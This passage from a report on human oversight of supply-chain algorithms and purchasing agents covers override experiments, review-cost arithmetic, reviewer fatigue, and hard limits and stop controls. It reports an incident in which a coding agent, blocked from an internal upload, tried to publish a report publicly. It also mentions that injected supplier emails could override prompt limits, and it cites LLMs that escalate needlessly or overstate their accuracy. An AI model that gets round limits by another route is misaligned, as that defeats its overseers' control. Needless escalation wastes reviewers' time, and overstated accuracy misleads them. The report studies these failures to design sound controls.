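But other differences between the trials could matter. The earlier tool proposed only removals, so every override kept a product, and a buyer reluctant to drop products would have erred in the same direction each time. In the later trial, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, and their changes averaged close to zero. The algorithm and the merchants may also have improved between the trials. George Mason University reported in 2021 that the researchers were planning further experiments with the first retailer, so the later trial may have taken place at a company that already knew how much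 its vetoes had cost.

Incentives can change how people override a tool even when the tool stays the same. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's advice on what shops should stock. Of their overrides, 7% were downward for company-owned shops, compared with 37% for independent shops, whose owners preferred to carry less. For the independent shops, the managers often turned down products that would probably have sold.

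Neither car-parts trial randomly assigned whether people changed the forecast or the final decision. An experiment that did would need three groups of products: one with no human changes, one with changes to the forecast, and one with changes to the final decision. Until someone runs it, letting people adjust inputs is a reasonable default, though the evidence for it is indirect. It has a clear weakness when shipments go missing, as they did in InventoryBench, because a planner who could change only the demand forecast would have to enter more demand than they expected in order to replace the lost goods.

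### How an adjustment can make a forecast worse

Even a well-informed person can make forecasts less accurate, and the web appendix gives the condition. Let *ε* be the software's forecast minus true demand, and *η* the change that a person makes to the forecast. The variance of the final error is:

Var(*ε* + *η*) = Var(*ε*) + Var(*η*) + 2 Cov(*ε*, *η*)

Var(*η*) is positive however much the person knows, so every round of adjustments adds some noise. The covariance Cov(*ε*, *η*) is negative when the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjustments reduce the variance only if this covariance is below −½ Var(*η*).

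Suppose the software's forecast for the shop in the earlier example is 20 units too high in half of all weeks and 20 too low in the rest, and the planner changes it by 20 every week. A change in the right direction removes the error, and one in the wrong direction doubles it to 40. If the planner is right in three weeks out of four, the average squared error is ¼ × 40² = 400, the same as without a planner (20² = 400). The planner has to be right more than three-quarters of the time to reduce the average squared error. With changes of 10 units, the planner has to be right more than five-eighths of the time.

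The merchants met the condition comfortably. Their changes had a variance of 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065. The changes hardly affected the forecasts' average bias, so most of the gain came from knowing which forecasts were wrong.

The gain was also uneven. Measured by mean squared error, forecasts for growth products were 61% more accurate when merchants could adjust them, while forecasts for established products were about equally accurate either way. When products were ranked by the gross margin they had earned the year before, the top tenth accounted for two-thirds of the increase in profit, and the top two-tenths accounted for 97%. In some of the lower tenths, the merchants reduced profit. If they had adjusted only the three-tenths of products where they clearly helped, the company would have gained about 7% more than it did by letting them adjust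 everything. That estimate relies on hindsight, because it uses the same data to choose the best groups and to measure their gains, so a company should confirm such a choice on new data.

Kesavan and colleagues explain the pattern by the merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. A merchant has more reason to take care over a product that earns a lot, more room to improve the forecast for a new one, and probably better information when the supplier is large. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products whether margins were high or low, so they did not intervene less often where they had little to add.

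Most adjustments elsewhere are less successful. *Forecast value added in demand planning* pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and finds that adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half the products. Upward changes were more likely to do harm, while downward changes usually helped, especially large ones. The paper finds little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. These results are averages over forecasts and may have little to do with profit.

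### Missing costs and old habits

Some overrides show that the software's objective is incomplete. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers regularly moved orders that the system had scheduled for busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The system counted this as a departure from the best plan because it ignored the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. A company in this position gains more from correcting the software's objective than from having managers make the same correction every week.

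Other managers change the timing of orders for worse reasons. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment (2022)* reports a field experiment and describes store managers who kept postponing recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended nothing. It attributes both patterns to behavioural bias. Sensible and biased changes of date look the same in an order log, so someone has to compare the costs that follow.

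Zara's clearance sales offer a detailed example of bias. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied a tool that recommended price cuts to maximise revenue. The tool had increased clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot. Zara considered human oversight important and let a manager in each country set the final price, but expected the managers to follow the tool. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0% of the recommendations, and franchise managers accepted 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the tool had recommended leaving unchanged.

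The managers' pay rose with revenue, so their incentives matched the tool's objective, but their habits did not. Before the tool arrived, they had cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and merged price groups so they had fewer prices to set. Inventory figures were still prominent on their screens. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that stock would last at the current rate of sale.

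With each additional price group to manage, managers in own-store countries became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Under the heavier workload, own-store managers seem to have returned to their old rule, and franchise managers seem to have left more of the work to the software. A company that gives its reviewers more decisions therefore cannot assume that they will all start approving the tool's output without checking it.

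In 2011 Zara changed the tool's screen to show managers the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' acceptance then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of own-store managers. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Acceptance rose most among managers who had followed the tool least and fell among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be managers returning to their usual behaviour after an unusual year.

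IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) also reports that managers who deviated more from the recommendations earned less revenue. This suggests that the recommendations were good, but the pilot is better evidence, because managers in difficult markets may both deviate more and earn less.

### Predicting overrides

Software can also account for people's likely reactions before it gives an instruction. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Some packers had a better solution than the algorithm's. Others were unable or unwilling to follow an awkward packing plan exactly, and they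 lost time before reaching for a larger box.

The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would switch to a larger box, and had the algorithm prescribe the larger box from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model picked out, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Larger boxes use more material, but workers could follow the new plan more often. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the time this saved outweighs the extra material and that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year.

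The fashion retailer Zalando tried to predict which overrides of its pricing algorithms would lose money. The algorithms set discounts by default, and category managers can replace those discounts with their own. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the company. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando. For each proposed override, the researchers compared the profit margins that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price.

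The first experiment, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, tested blocking only the overrides that were predicted to perform poorly. Blocking them increased profit, most of all where the prediction was worst. The second experiment, on 650,000 products in eight countries, tested blocking all overrides. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, although the overrides predicted to perform well did increase profit. A company that looked only at the overall effect on profit might have concluded that its category managers made no difference, when some of their overrides raised profit and others lowered it.

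One likely reason for the losses is that category managers always set the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm sets a separate one for each. But managers also know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, and blocking only the overrides that the software predicts will do badly keeps some of that knowledge. Because the filter relies on the software's predictions, it could also block a manager who has noticed that they are wrong. A company that uses such a filter should let through a random sample of the overrides it would otherwise block and check how they perform.

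### What people added to an LLM's decisions

The field experiments above involved forecasting models and optimisers. Baek and colleagues ran a classroom experiment with an LLM, using the ordering game described earlier and three H&M products. The 69 participants completed 187 games in total. Each participant was meant to play every product once and use each of three ways of working once, in random combinations. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose their comparisons after seeing the results. The scores are again profit as a share of the margin on all demand.

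| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| LLM, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| LLM, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing both orders and the LLM's reasoning | 0.534 |

People who saw the LLM's advice and then decided did best, by a statistically significant margin over the LLM alone and both other ways of working. Occasional guidance brought no visible benefit over leaving the LLM alone. Baek and colleagues caution that better models or more frequent, structured guidance could narrow that gap or reverse it. Players who only gave guidance had to wait for the next pause, so a missed problem could last up to four periods.

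This result is better than most. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which teams of people and AI often failed to beat the better of the two working alone. The players, however, were volunteers in a class who had no grade at stake and one product to think about, unlike a planner with hundreds of orders to approve. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the LLM's suggested order from that of its written reasoning. Separating them would take an experiment that varied only the explanation.

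**The share of people who benefited.** The average score can rise even if nobody works well with the LLM. If weak players copied it and strong players ignored it, the group would do better on average than either the LLM or unaided players, but no one would have beaten both the LLM and their own unaided score.

Nobody played the same product both with and without the LLM, so the researchers could not measure each person's gain. They proved a minimum for the share of people who gained instead. For each person without LLM support, they took the higher of that person's score and the LLM's own average as a benchmark. Then, for any score *t*:

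share who gained ≥ (share of benchmarks at or below *t*) − (share of LLM-assisted scores at or below *t*)

Suppose 70% of the benchmarks are at or below 0.5 but only 30% of the assisted scores are. Because the groups are random, the same shares should hold for everybody. Even if everyone who scores 0.5 or less with the LLM also has a benchmark of 0.5 or less, another 40% of people have such a benchmark but score above 0.5 with the LLM, so they must have gained. Instead of fixing the threshold at 0.5, the researchers used the threshold *t* that gave the largest difference between the two shares.

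The minimum was 60.5% for the first product (95% confidence interval 36% to 81%), 30.2% for the second (12% to 58%) and 35.9% for the third (16% to 66%). The intervals are wide, and the fact that they exclude zero is weak evidence because the largest difference between two samples can't be negative. With about 21 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of up to 17 percentage points on average. Only the figure for the first product is strong evidence. The average gain over the benchmark was also clearly positive for the first product and indistinguishable from zero for the other two.

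The players' changes suggest how they helped. The game with the third product included lost orders, which the formula could not detect and the LLM sometimes missed. Late in that game, players consistently ordered more than the LLM advised. With the second product, a blazer, they ordered less than the LLM advised in summer and more as autumn approached. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the LLM use the same kind of judgement but make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

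People don't always respond well to disruption. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a replenishment system tried at Alibaba, whose orders buyers could not change, had fewer stockouts and lower inventory than human buyers. Most of the paper's authors worked for Alibaba. During China's Covid lockdowns, the buyers panicked and ordered too much, which caused a bullwhip effect. The algorithm could limit this because it had learned to recognise changes in suppliers' behaviour. In the classroom, a calm observer could improve on the formula because it did not account for lost shipments, but Alibaba's software could already respond to the change in supply.

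### When a person's approval gives false comfort

Rules that require a person to check automated decisions usually assume that the check works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on government algorithms. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software makes a particular decision, which is closer to what this report calls human control.

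Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. Requiring human review then makes matters worse, in Green's view, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies blame the junior employee who was supposed to catch the error. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of review works, and get public approval before they start. Some of the policies also apply outside government, and Green says much of the analysis does too.

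The supply-chain experiments contradict the first step if it means that people never improve on software. Buyers improved on it for new car parts, merchants by changing forecasts, and students in the ordering game. But the experiments strongly support Green's demand for evidence. The first car-parts retailer was losing profit because of a safeguard, and it could not have reliably known this without the trial. At Zara, sensible incentives and a successful pilot were not enough to make managers use the tool well.

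Zalando's procedures show how little an approval may involve. Category managers propose discounts, and pricing managers approve or reject them in batches that can contain thousands of products. The pricing managers check whether the overall level of discount suits the country, but do not consider individual prices. This is a sensible way to control a budget, but counting it as a review of each price would be a mistake.

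None of the experiments measured whether human review leads organisations to adopt bad systems, and the tools at Zara and Alibaba were better than the habits they replaced. Green is mainly concerned with courts, welfare offices and police forces, where the software may be biased or wrong and a decision affects someone's rights. A retailer can measure the profit from an override within months, so Green's standard of evidence is much easier to meet in a supply chain, and companies have little excuse for not trying to meet it.

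### Measuring the value of overrides

A company can run the same kind of experiment on its own planners. Planners work as usual, but when one submits a change to an order, the ordering system randomly sends either the planner's version or the software's and stores both. The difference in later profit between the two groups of orders is the value of the overrides.

For replenishment, the draw should assign each product to one group for several lead times, rather than assign each order separately. If the planner raises this week's order from 79 to 100, the base-stock formula will order 21 fewer units next week, which mixes up the effects of the two decisions. Products that customers readily substitute for each other should go into the same group, because a shortage of one increases sales of the other.

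Some overrides are too important to withhold, such as stopping an order for a product under a safety recall. The planner can mark these before the draw, and the company should report them separately. Planners who know that the company will withhold half of their overrides may take less care or exaggerate their changes. Withholding only 10% reduces this problem, but the company then needs nearly three times as many overrides for an equally precise estimate.

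Profit should be the main measure because a more accurate forecast can still be less profitable. In the shop, each unit short costs 4 in lost margin and each unit left over costs 1. If the planner's forecast leads to 10 units too many, it costs 10, while a more accurate software forecast that leads to 8 too few costs 32. In the later car-parts experiment, merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, yet forecast accuracy did not measurably change for either. Accuracy should still be recorded because it can help explain a change in profit.

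The company should then compare results by product type, choosing the types before it looks at the data. Obvious choices are new and established products, high and low margins, and reliable and unreliable suppliers. Some groups may be too small to show a difference. A common rule of thumb is that each arm needs 16 × (standard deviation / difference to be detected)² products. If profit per product has a standard deviation of 100 and the company wants to detect a gain of 10, it needs 1,600 products with overrides and 1,600 without. If only 3% of its products are new, it would need a range of more than 100,000 to test new ones separately. Detecting a gain of 40 would require only 100 products in each arm, so a short trial can still reveal a large benefit.

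Overrides must also add enough value to cover the cost of reviewing orders that people leave unchanged. If a planner reviews ten orders for every one changed, and each review costs 2, the average override must add more than 20. If it adds less, the company can stop the reviews or have people check fewer orders. That choice is part of deciding what an agent may do alone.

Average profit is a poor measure of how well a planner prevents rare disasters. A planner whose ordinary overrides lose a little money might still be worth employing if they stop one order for 1,927 units that should have been 79. Such an order may never occur during the trial, so the company can add faulty orders to the planner's queue, block them from reaching the supplier, and count how many the planner stops. The faulty orders have to be rare and arrive on ordinary working days, because a planner who expects them will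 check more carefully than usual.

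## Deciding what an agent may do alone

Once a company has measured how often an agent errs and how much planners improve its decisions, it can divide the work between them. Some decisions involve so little money and come up so often that checking them costs more than the mistakes do. Others should stay with a person even if the agent is usually right. For the rest, the company can let the agent act alone up to a set limit and pass anything beyond it to a planner.

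### Six tests for keeping a decision with a person

The tests for letting an agent act alone concern the decision rather than the software. How much could a mistake cost? Can the company undo it? Is there time for a person to review the decision? Has the company tested the agent in similar situations? Do people know something relevant that is missing from the data? Does the company have a duty to the people affected, such as giving them notice or treating them fairly?

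The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, includes severity, reversibility and complexity among the factors for judging an agent's risk. A change that is easy to undo in a database may still be hard to reverse in practice if it has triggered a contract or a sale.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, sorted its decisions this way. It scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports savings on licences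 but no error rates, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence of how well it works.

The table applies the six tests to four supply-chain decisions.

| Test | Routine reorder | Emergency air shipment | Dropping a supplier | Rationing a scarce medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | Small | A large freight bill or a stopped factory | Months of disruption | Patients' health |
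| Reversible? | Mostly, by ordering less next week | Not after take-off | Slowly, if at all | Not for a patient who goes without |
| Time available | A day or more | Hours | Weeks | Hours to days |
| Novelty | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Knowledge missing from the data | Usually little | Whether the delay is real | The supplier's plans and past favours | Clinical need |
| Duties to others | Few | Promises to customers | Contract terms, fair dealing | Patients and hospitals |
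| Who decides | The agent, within limits | The agent prepares, a person approves | A person | People set the priorities |

The routine reorder passes easily. If the costs in the shop example are in dollars, ordering 184 units once instead of the correct 79 costs about $110, because 105 extra units remain after one week and 5 after two.

The air shipment is harder because waiting is also costly. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* gives a hypothetical case in which an agent mistakes a lag in the data for a late delivery and books expensive air freight, but the original goods arrive on time. A planner could have learned that the delivery was on schedule by phoning the carrier. The company can often gain time for that call by having the agent collect quotes and reserve space with free cancellation, and leaving the planner to decide whether to fly the goods.

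Companies rarely need to drop a supplier in a hurry, so there is little reason to delegate the decision to an agent. But an agent can drop one by accident. If it sends each reorder to whichever supplier is cheapest that day, a long-standing supplier can lose all the company's business through hundreds of small decisions, none of which looks like a termination. The company can guard against this by requiring a person's approval before a supplier's share of orders falls by more than a set amount in a month.

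The agent's usual objective is wrong for the medicine. The critical fractile weighs margin against holding cost, and neither measures what happens to a patient who goes untreated. Clinicians and managers have to decide who comes first, because that decision fails the tests of loss, reversibility and duty, however good the agent's record on ordinary orders. The agent can then apply their priorities to hundreds of hospital orders faster than a person could, as long as a hospital with an unusual case can reach someone with the authority to make an exception.

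### When a review pays for itself

For ordinary purchases, a company can compare the cost of review with the losses it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that an order is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Without review, the expected loss per order is *pL*.

With review, the company pays a cost *c* for every order it checks. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong orders, so the company still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on the others. The reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the right orders by changing or delaying them, at a loss of *g* each, which adds (1 − *p*)*fg*. Review pays when these three costs come to less than *pL*:

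*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fg* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides gives the review rule:

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·g*

Suppose 2% of orders are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them. Each review costs $15, and the reviewer spoils 5% of correct orders, at a loss of $200 each. The right-hand side is 15 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 200 = $24.80, and *p·d* is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012. Review therefore saves money when a wrong order would lose more than about $2,067. These numbers are illustrative, and changing them can change the threshold considerably.

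| Change to one input | Review pays above a loss of |
|---|---|
| None | $2,067 |
| 10% of orders are wrong | $400 |
| 0.2% of orders are wrong | $20,817 |
| The reviewer catches 20% of wrong orders | $6,200 |
| The reviewer spoils no right orders | $1,250 |

Companies can easily overlook the spoiled orders, which make up $9.80 of the $24.80. Companies can estimate *f* and *g* from override experiments like those described earlier.

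The value of *p* should be the error rate among similar orders, because the average over all orders can be misleading. The shop's mistyped order for 1,927 units would leave it with stock that costs about $18,000 to hold until it sells. Such an order is also far more likely to be wrong than an order for 79. If half of all orders this unusual are wrong, review is worth its cost whenever an error would lose more than $67. An order's size relative to past orders is therefore a better trigger for review than its value alone.

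*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simpler version of the rule, assuming a reviewer who catches every error and introduces none. Review is then worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong decision, *pL*, exceeds the cost of review, *c*, so an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, that threshold is 75%.

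One study tested whether eight LLMs make sensible choices about when to escalate a decision to a person, using records of real decisions such as whether hotel guests kept their bookings. Each model made a prediction, usually with a hint stating how accurate such predictions are, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5 mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5 nano did so at 91%. For two other models, the estimated accuracy at which they would escalate half the time was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certainly right. Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

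When the researchers told GPT-5 mini the cost ratio and gave it more room to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Newer models may do better. But a company that leaves escalation to the model's judgement relies on a threshold that nobody chose and that may change when the supplier updates the model. It is safer to take *p* from the company's own test records and have ordinary software apply the rule.

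### When the same mistake repeats

The review rule applies to each order separately, so it does not account for a mistake that many orders share. If one faulty assumption affects 1,000 orders and each loses $500, the company loses $500,000. No order comes near the $2,067 threshold, so nobody reviews them. The faulty assumption could be a wrong exchange rate, a duplicated sales file or an inventory figure that an LLM made up.

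The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of eight servers in 2012. An old function on that server no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A purchasing agent that fails to register its own orders would make the same kind of mistake, although replenishment is much slower than share trading.

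Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Staff had to notice the breach on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, which would have revealed millions going out against 212 coming in.

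A company therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single orders, and software separate from the agent has to enforce them. A daily spending limit contains the damage from a fault that affects the whole product range. A limit for each item stops an agent that keeps reordering the same product or splits a large order into small ones. A limit for each supplier contains the damage if a misleading price list or email leads the agent to buy too much from one company. All of these limits have to count outstanding orders, which Knight's position limits left out.

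A fault that makes every order 5% too large may not show up in the totals, because the excess can fall within the normal variation of a busy week. In the shop, if the lead time in the file stays at three weeks instead of two, the agent keeps 105 extra units in stock all year. That costs $105 a week, so the loss passes $2,067 in the twentieth week, although every order after the first looks normal.

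Checking a small random sample of cheap orders helps catch such faults. Suppose a company places 4,000 orders a day and a fault affects 1,000 of them. If a reviewer catches 60% of the faulty orders they check, each randomly chosen order has a 15% chance of revealing the fault. The chance of finding at least one faulty order in a sample of 20 is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. At $15 per order, the sample costs $300 to check, and it could save the whole $500,000 if the company holds the day's orders until the check is finished. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent. If the fault is in a figure that reviewers never check, a sample of any size will miss it.

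### How many decisions people can check

Even a low escalation rate can produce more cases than planners can review. If an agent places 4,000 orders a day and escalates 5%, planners get 200 cases, which take 10 hours at three minutes each. One planner working eight hours a day would finish 160 and leave 40, so the backlog would reach 200 after five working days. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on software agents, makes the general point that a percentage does not define an operating policy without the expected number of cases.

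Planning for the average day is also a mistake, because many orders become unusual at once when a port closes. If the rate rises to 20%, the planners have 40 hours of review to do on a day when they are also phoning carriers and customers.

Three minutes may not be enough for a review either. At a labour cost of $60 an hour, three minutes cost $3, while the $15 in the review rule covers fifteen minutes. If the shorter review catches only 20% of wrong orders and spoils as many right ones as the longer review, it is worth its cost only when a wrong order would lose the company more than $3,200, compared with $2,067 for the longer one. But spending fifteen minutes on each of 200 orders takes 50 hours a day, so the company has to escalate fewer orders, hire more planners or accept less effective reviews.

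Overload makes reviewers less careful as well as slower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company, which makes the Claude models, had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject a coding agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it in 13.6% of cases, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

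Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces human approval with an automatic check, and the testers were not protecting their own work. The absolute rates may therefore be lower than for a planner who has to deal with the surplus stock. The decline over a session is more relevant, since planners also approve long runs of similar requests. Unnecessary escalations lengthen those runs and make the necessary escalations less valuable. If *d* in the review rule fell from 17% to 5%, the threshold would rise from about $7,300 to $24,800.

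*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. On a deliberately difficult set of coding actions, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check everything, compared with 42% under the best policy, which escalated 64% of actions. Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the exact percentages don't carry over to real reviewers. The general finding, that reviewing fewer actions can stop more of the dangerous ones, carries over only if real reviewers tire in a similar way.

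People may review approvals more carefully when there are fewer, larger ones. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent rejected 3% of single requests but 39% of plans. Part of the difference may be because people have preferences about plans, or because plans contain more mistakes. In replenishment, a planner could approve a new lead time or demand forecast once, and the agent could then place the hundred orders that follow from it.

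For each escalation, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends showing who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence and options, why the software cannot decide, what is on hold and what will restart it. For consequential cases, it suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. For the order of 184, the planner would see the change in lead time from two weeks to three and the document supporting it, then enter a lead time before seeing the proposed quantity.

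### Hard limits and escalation conditions

A hard limit blocks an action, while an escalation condition sends it to a person who can allow it. A company needs both because a hard limit is difficult to set at the right level, even though the earlier simulations showed that one alone can steady an agent. If the shop sends orders above 150 units to a planner and blocks any above 450, the planner can approve 184 units for a genuine delay, but the order for 1,927 cannot go through.

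*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common set of escalation conditions. The agent should ask a person when its chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds its spending limit. A purchasing agent should also escalate when its inputs fall outside the range the company tested, such as a new supplier or a lead time that has just doubled.

An agent can stay within its spending limits and still make purchases that cause problems. Zhang (2026), in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose software moves orders to a second supplier during a shortage, within its permitted tolerances. The parts arrive on time but have different warranty terms, which the company discovers only when defects increase. In another example, an agent buys during a price spike and stays within its tolerance,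 but the invoices are 12% outside the expected range and the buyer disputes them. Zhang therefore wants companies to encode approved suppliers and substitution rules as well as amounts. In the warranty case, the rule could let the agent switch suppliers only if the contract terms match.

These restrictions belong outside the model. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never spend more than $5,000", is only one of the pieces of text that influence an LLM's output. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" it, and a supplier's email could contain text that overrides it. The model's own mistakes can also disable the safeguard. If an agent wrongly concludes that a shipment is lost, it will not treat a second order as unusual. Separate software can check that order against a fixed number, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

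For the same reason, the check must use separate data. A limit based on last year's sales would block the order for 1,927 units, but a limit of three times the formula's recommendation would allow it, because the formula used the same wrong lead time.

A limit also has to cover every route to the same result. Anthropic describes an incident in which its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. A purchasing agent that cannot order from one supplier might similarly try another, or use a different budget code. These workarounds fail if all orders have to pass through one checkpoint and the agent has no other login or payment method. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This rule is sensible for purchasing too, since repeated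 blocks suggest that something is wrong with the agent or the limit.

### When nobody responds

The company has to decide in advance what happens when an escalated decision gets no answer. Sending the order anyway makes the review optional, but cancelling it can be costly. If the shop orders nothing this week, it will be about 50 units short on average when that order would have arrived, which costs about $200.

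Part of a decision is often safe whichever explanation is correct. If nobody has confirmed the longer lead time behind an order of 184 units, the system can send the 79 that the shop needs either way and hold the other 105 until somebody checks. For an air shipment, it can let the reservation lapse or book the flight, depending on which mistake would cost more. A supplier under review keeps its contract until a person decides otherwise. A medicine request needs a deputy and a telephone call, because no automatic answer is acceptable for long.

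An order can also become outdated while it waits for approval. If the system calculates it on Monday and a planner approves it on Friday, sales and deliveries in between may have made the quantity wrong. The software should recalculate the order before sending it, and request approval again if the quantity has changed materially.

### Stopping and reversing an agent

Knight's staff had several chances to stop their system. Before the market opened, the system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the system, so they looked for the cause while the orders continued. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

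A company should therefore let planners stop an agent before anyone understands the fault, and should write down which signs justify a stop. Stopping is easier for the shop than it was for Knight, because with a two-week lead time the shop loses little by sending its orders a day late. If the pause lasts longer, the shop needs another way to order, such as the base-stock formula with a lead time confirmed by phone.

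Switching off the model may leave orders waiting in a queue, so the stop has to block the checkpoint that orders pass through before they are sent. Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* (2026), an interview with a payments company executive, recommends that companies be able to pause or revoke an agent's authority immediately and that its permissions expire on a set date. An expiry date also ends the permissions of agents that everyone has forgotten.

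Reversing an agent's mistaken orders takes longer than stopping the agent. Planners can first cancel the orders that suppliers have not accepted, then the expensive ones closest to shipping. The agent should not choose the cancellations, because it may still be relying on the assumption that caused the mistake. If it keeps notes between orders, somebody has to correct them before it restarts. Suppliers may read a sudden wave of cancellations as a collapse in demand and cut production, so the company should tell them what happened.

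The company can test these controls on a quiet day. It can submit an order above the hard limit, leave an escalation unanswered, and press the stop button with harmless orders in the queue, then check which orders still go out.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

An agent's authority should grow as people check more of its decisions. If planners check 150 independent orders and find no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, provided the planners would have noticed any mistakes. It could then let the agent act alone on higher-value orders for the type of product checked. Orders that share a supplier file or a forecast are not independent, so 150 orders from one morning are much weaker evidence than 150 spread over several months.

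An agent cannot earn autonomy this way for rare decisions. A company that drops ten suppliers a year would need 15 years to collect 150 cases, and by then it would have replaced the agent many times. The company should also return the agent to a smaller limit whenever it changes the model, rewrites the prompt or adds a data source, and keep it there until the agent passes the tests again.

A company should reduce an agent's autonomy faster than it expands it, because errors tend to come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of coding agents and a separate set of simulated tasks. In both, a model that took account of earlier incidents predicted later ones better than one that ignored them. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the coding sessions they used for testing contained only 52 incidents. Still, there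 is an obvious reason for purchasing errors to cluster, since a wrong stock figure stays in the system and affects the next order. After a serious error, a company should tighten the agent's limits at once instead of waiting for the monthly average to worsen.

Frequent changes of control take up planners' time, because they have to learn the state of hundreds of products each time they take over. Yan and colleagues include a cost for every handover in their model. A company can avoid constant switching by making the condition for restoring authority stricter than the condition for removing it. For example, it might lower the agent's limit after two confirmed errors in a week and raise it again only after four weeks without a confirmed error.

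### Full autonomy or human approval

Cost is part of the case for full autonomy in fast, routine work. When a wrong order costs $110 and a review costs $15, reviewing every order loses money unless a large share of them are wrong. Approval may also give little protection, as the planted commands showed, and it takes attention that planners need for unusual cases. In Food Logistics' *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions by 2031*, the Gartner analyst Julia von Massow says companies want software to make decisions more consistent as well as faster.

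The best reply is that speed also multiplies mistakes, and the arithmetic holds only while those mistakes are unrelated. This is a strong argument for limiting the total an agent may order alone, but a weaker one for having a person approve every order, because a planner who sees orders one at a time may not notice a fault that makes each of them slightly wrong. Many routine orders are also not urgent, so the company can usually hold a day's batch for an hour while somebody checks a sample.

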